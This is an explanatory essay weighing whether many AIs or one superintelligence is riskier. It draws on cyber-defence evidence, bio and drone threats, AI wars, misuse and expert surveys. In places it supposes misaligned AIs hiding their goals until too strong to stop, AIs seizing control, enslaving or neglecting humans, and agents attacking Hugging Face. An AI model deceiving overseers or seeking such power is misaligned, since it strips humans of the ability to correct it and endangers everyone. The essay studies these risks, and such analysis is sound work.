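A society of many AIs is less risky than a single superintelligence only if a few aligned AIs can protect humans from a larger number of misaligned ones, and nobody can cause a global disaster before the others can react. If both conditions hold, extra AIs add protection. But if one bad AI or owner is enough to cause a catastrophe, each extra one adds danger, and a single carefully built system might be safer. In late 2026, the evidence on these conditions was fairly good for one part of computer security and thin almost everywhere else.

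### One AI or ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to explain why they prefer many AIs. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, the chance that it is aligned is 10%. If a large population of superintelligences survives instead, about a tenth of them will be on the side of humans. Humans might also join a coalition with AIs that aren't aligned, much as small states gain influence through alliances.

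They say humanity could survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs were aligned, but they don't say how many that is. A simple calculation, which is not from their paper and assumes ten AIs of equal strength, shows how much the chance of survival depends on that number.

| Chance that each AI is aligned | What keeps humans safe | Ten independent AIs | One AI, or ten that share the same fate |
|---|---|---|---|
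| 10% | At least one aligned AI | 65% | 10% |
| 10% | At least five aligned AIs | 0.16% | 10% |
| 90% | At least five aligned AIs | 99.99% | 90% |
| 90% | No misaligned AI at all | 35% | 90% |

When alignment usually fails, ten AIs are safer than one if humans need only one or two aligned AIs. The chance of getting at least two is 26%, but the chance of at least three is only 7%. When alignment usually works, ten AIs are safer than one only if humans can survive two misaligned AIs.

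The last column shows the risk of correlated failure, since ten AIs that all turn out the same way are no better than one. But in the second and fourth rows, the odds are better when the AIs all turn out the same way. Variety helps if the good AIs can restrain the bad ones. If they can't, people would do better to choose one design and test it extremely carefully.

A larger population of AIs makes the outcome more predictable, but not necessarily better. If each of a thousand independent AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, the number of aligned ones will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. Humans would then be practically certain to be safe if their safety required 50 aligned AIs, but practically certain to be unsafe if it required 200.

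The thought experiment also gives each AI the same 10% chance of being aligned in both futures. A single project without rivals might use the extra time to raise its chance, as MacAskill hopes. If it reached 30%, it would be a better bet than ten AIs built in a hurry at 10% each, unless one aligned AI out of the ten was enough.

### Who finds the flaw first

How many aligned AIs humans need depends heavily on whether attacking is easier than defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that in software, attackers have the advantage when both sides have small budgets. Suppose a program has 100 equally obscure flaws and each side finds one at random. There is only a 1% chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found. If the defender repairs 90 flaws and the attacker finds ten, the attacker still has about a two-in-three chance of finding an unrepaired one. If the defender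 repairs 99, that chance falls to 10%. AI lets both sides search much harder, so it should help defenders most where they can find nearly every flaw.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tested whether this happens in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about a dozen large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Mythos to search their own and open-source software for flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, excluded Chinese and Russian firms, and independent security researchers didn't get access either. Mosk used public records of software flaws to compare the firms that had Mythos with those that couldn't get it.

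The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese and Russian firms, and took no longer to fix them. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterward, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that attacks became rarer. In a comparison with large firms outside China, Mosk found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. If a firm goes from disclosing 1,000 flaws to disclosing 2,500, and attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the share exploited falls from 1.4% to about 0.6% without any attack failing. Still, attackers made no noticeable use of the extra flaws, some of which would presumably have caused trouble later if the firms hadn't found them. Mosk could see when firms issued repairs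 but not when customers installed them.

Defenders in this study also had a better tool, Mythos, than most attackers, because one company decided who could use it. If every attacker and defender had received Mythos at the same time, the result might have been quite different. The best evidence that AI helps defence comes from a rather centralised arrangement. It supports giving defenders a head start. A distributed society could do that only if developers agreed to it or someone forced them to.

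Firms without the model got some indirect help, because independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, started looking elsewhere. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the privileged firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. But a country that relies on a foreign AI supplier for its defence can lose access at short notice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that a supplier or its government can withdraw it.

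Defenders must also repair the flaws they find. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical model of attackers and repairs, treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. A hospital that learns of 100 flaws a week but can repair only 40 has a growing backlog, while one that could repair 100 but finds only 40 leaves the rest open to attackers. In one of the model's scenarios, attackers get ahead because discovery doesn't improve enough, even though patching does. Repairs can also introduce new flaws or break old software, so *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls for automatic proof that a repair does neither.

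Small organisations are probably in the most danger. Attackers used to ignore a village clinic's unusual booking system because breaking into it took too much skilled work. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that AI could make such targets worth attacking. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a different problem for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. A language model can write a convincing but false report of a flaw in seconds, and an expert may need hours or days to reject it.

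The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and says this depends partly on who gets access to the models. That still seems right after Mosk's results. Rich firms with early access can apparently keep up with attackers for now, but a distributed society would also include people and organizations without that money or access.

### Slower repairs

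The evidence is much weaker in biology. Nobody can easily repeat Mosk's study with diseases, because biology has nothing quite like the public register of software flaws. The case for worry is mostly an argument that creating a dangerous disease could come to require less skill and money. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's people. Rapid technological progress could help someone create an even deadlier disease, and without serious preparation a single release could kill most people on Earth.

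Good defences exist, or nearly do. The same paper recommends germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems for spotting new diseases early. Their great advantage is that they work against diseases nobody has identified yet. But people have to install the lamps and store the masks in advance, in poor countries as well as rich ones, while an attacker can choose the time and place. Even if AI designed a better lamp within days, it could take years for every school to buy one.

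Small drones may favour attackers too. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a drone swarm currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. A large aircraft hangar could hold one insect-sized armed drone for every person alive, so an attacker might be able to build such a force in secret.

If these dangers are as great as they seem, a distributed society would have to prepare for them before the weapons became cheap. A single authority could prevent others from making a deadly disease, but if that authority were a misaligned AI, nobody would be left to stop it from making one.

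### Humans as bystanders

Two AIs at war might attack each other's power stations. This could kill a great many people even if neither AI hated humans, because hospitals, water pumps and refrigerators also need electricity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long, indecisive wars, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They concede that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI.

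Suppose ten independent AIs give humans a 65% chance of a good start, but wars between the AIs then have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each year. After about 186 years, the chance that humans are still safe falls to 10%, the same as with a single AI that has a 10% chance of being aligned and never goes to war. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, that drop takes almost 1,900 years. Which future is safer can therefore depend on how far ahead someone looks and on whether the AIs get better at keeping the peace.

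Better defences can make war more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a nuclear power that builds an effective missile shield. It could then attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the shield was ready. Some defences, such as lamps that kill germs, threaten nobody, but a distributed society would have to be careful with those that also make it safer to attack. The paper also mentions the danger of war when one great power is about to overtake another. AI could make such overtaking more common if it caused economies to grow quickly and at different rates.

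A future with a single superintelligence still carries a danger of war, because countries may race to build it first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) examines whether the United States should join such a race. People who favour a race usually assume that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, the Chinese government would understand it too. The paper concludes that the same assumptions that make a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous.

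A country that expected to lose the AI race might strike first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and prominent advocate of an American lead, for apparently assuming that China wouldn't start a preventive war. He also seems to assume that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences.

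With a single AI, most of the risk of war would thus come before it took control, while a society of many AIs would carry some risk for as long as it lasted. If building the first superintelligence required starting a nuclear war, the peace afterwards would be a weak reason to build it.

### A million owners

Most owners of a powerful AI would presumably use it for ordinary work, but some tools might let one person do unlimited damage. If each owner of such a tool had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, the yearly risk would be about 0.1% with a thousand owners and about 63% with a million. This is the arithmetic behind Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

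Developers can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this restrains only people who use the models on the developers' terms. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* notes that attackers who run a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. Some people will even give an AI destructive goals on purpose, for fun or attention. Somebody did this shortly after the launch of GPT-4, with an agent called ChaosGPT. It achieved little, but the same prank with a far more capable model might cause harm.

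*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice between one superintelligence and several "a real dilemma". Nobody can confidently predict how several will interact, so nobody can be confident that they will help humans. A single one would avoid this problem, but it would have absolute power, which its controllers would be greatly tempted to abuse.

The dilemma is less severe if people distinguish ordinary AI from the few systems that could help kill millions. A society could let every household own a capable assistant and still restrict models that are unusually good at designing diseases or breaking into power grids, just as countries already restrict plutonium far more tightly than cars. But ordinary assistants might become dangerous as they improve, and every country with enough computers would need to enforce the restrictions. To prevent misuse, a distributed society therefore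 needs some fairly strong common rules, even if no single authority ever governs it.

### How bad and how permanent

A future with more frequent disasters could still be the less risky one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns against ignoring an event because it is unlikely, since it may be bad enough to deserve as much concern as a likelier one. A 2% chance of killing all eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths, while a 50% chance of killing 100 million means 50 million.

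The two futures tend to fail differently:

| | One superintelligence | Many AIs and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of failure | One large gamble on the system and its controllers | Many smaller gambles, repeated every year |
| Severity | Usually affects everybody | Often local, unless attacks are easy or the AIs unite |
| Warning time | Possibly none | Early accidents are likely, but slow losses are easy to ignore |
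| Reversibility | Close to none | Good while humans can still overrule or replace AIs |

Wu thinks the risks are less severe with many AIs than with one. A single ruling AI could exterminate humans whenever it liked, whereas one AI among many would probably fail if it tried, because the others would get in its way. This is plausible if the other AIs need humans or care about them, but less convincing if they don't, because they would have no reason to stop a disease that killed humans but didn't harm computers.

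Survival might also be miserable. In Wu's worst case, the AIs enslave humans and later stop caring whether famine or disease kills them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* compares humans to chimpanzees, which have no say in what happens to their forests even though no single person or institution rules the world. Having many AIs makes deliberate extinction less likely but does little to prevent permanent neglect.

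A society of many has a limited advantage in warning time. A misaligned AI may hide its goals until it is too strong to stop. With many independent AIs, at least one is more likely to act too early, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and give people a chance to respond. But copies of one model might all wait for the same moment. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, gives people years of warning but no obvious time to act.

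Whether people can recover depends on how much control they have lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control exists at several levels and that losing a lower one needn't mean losing those above it. A hospital manager may no longer understand or direct the AI that schedules the nurses. If the hospital's board can still cancel the contract, and a court can still make the supplier obey, the loss is a nuisance. It becomes a catastrophe if an AI also controls the board's information and the court's decisions. People in a distributed society can appeal to a higher level for as long as humans or loyal AIs actually run it, but a single AI ruler by definition has no level above it.

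The best argument for starting with many AIs is probably that a society of many could later create a single authority if it needed one, whereas people who change their minds about a singleton can't remove it. When nobody is sure which future is better, it makes sense to avoid the choice that can't be undone. The argument has one important exception, because once a developer has published a model that can help almost anyone build a terrible weapon, no later authority can be sure of finding every copy. People who want to keep their options open should therefore be wary of spreading such models as well as of giving one system permanent control.

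### What researchers think

The business research firm Emerj interviewed 32 AI researchers with PhDs for a small and now old poll, which AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* dates to 2019. Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* reports that the firm asked them whether AI would "unite or fragment" as it developed. About 58% expected many separate AIs, 21% expected a single unified intelligence, and 21% answered neither or both.

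These percentages don't match whole numbers of people out of 32, but they would fit 24 answers split 14, 5 and 5, so some of the researchers may have skipped the question. Even if those 24 had been a random sample of AI researchers, the true share expecting many AIs could have been anywhere from about 39% to 76%. The sample wasn't random, and Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* notes that people who believed in the singularity may have been more willing to take part.

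The reasons they gave are more useful than the percentages. Many of those who expected separate AIs thought that competition between companies and countries would keep the AIs from merging. James Hughes thought a Chinese government AI was unlikely to merge with one from Google or Russia. Roman Yampolskiy instead expected AIs to converge on the best algorithms and shared data until they became one superintelligence. Emerj asked only which future was more likely, so a researcher could expect many AIs and still fear them.

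A newer and much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. Assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, they rated both competition between AI developers and the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks. They gave competition a 16.6% chance of leading to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

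With practical safety measures in place, the experts still put the chance of catastrophe from centralised power above 10%, but not the chance from competition. They apparently considered competition easier to manage. This gives only slight support to a distributed future, because "competition" in the survey meant companies or states rushing out unsafe AI. Such a race could end with one winner just as easily as with a society of many. The experts also still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for two other categories, weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment. Both categories could be serious problems in a world with many AIs.

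Researchers disagree even about whether advanced AI will be good or bad overall. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 64% gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. Its survey found that the experts who worried least also knew least about the main ideas in AI safety. Learning about those ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn about them.
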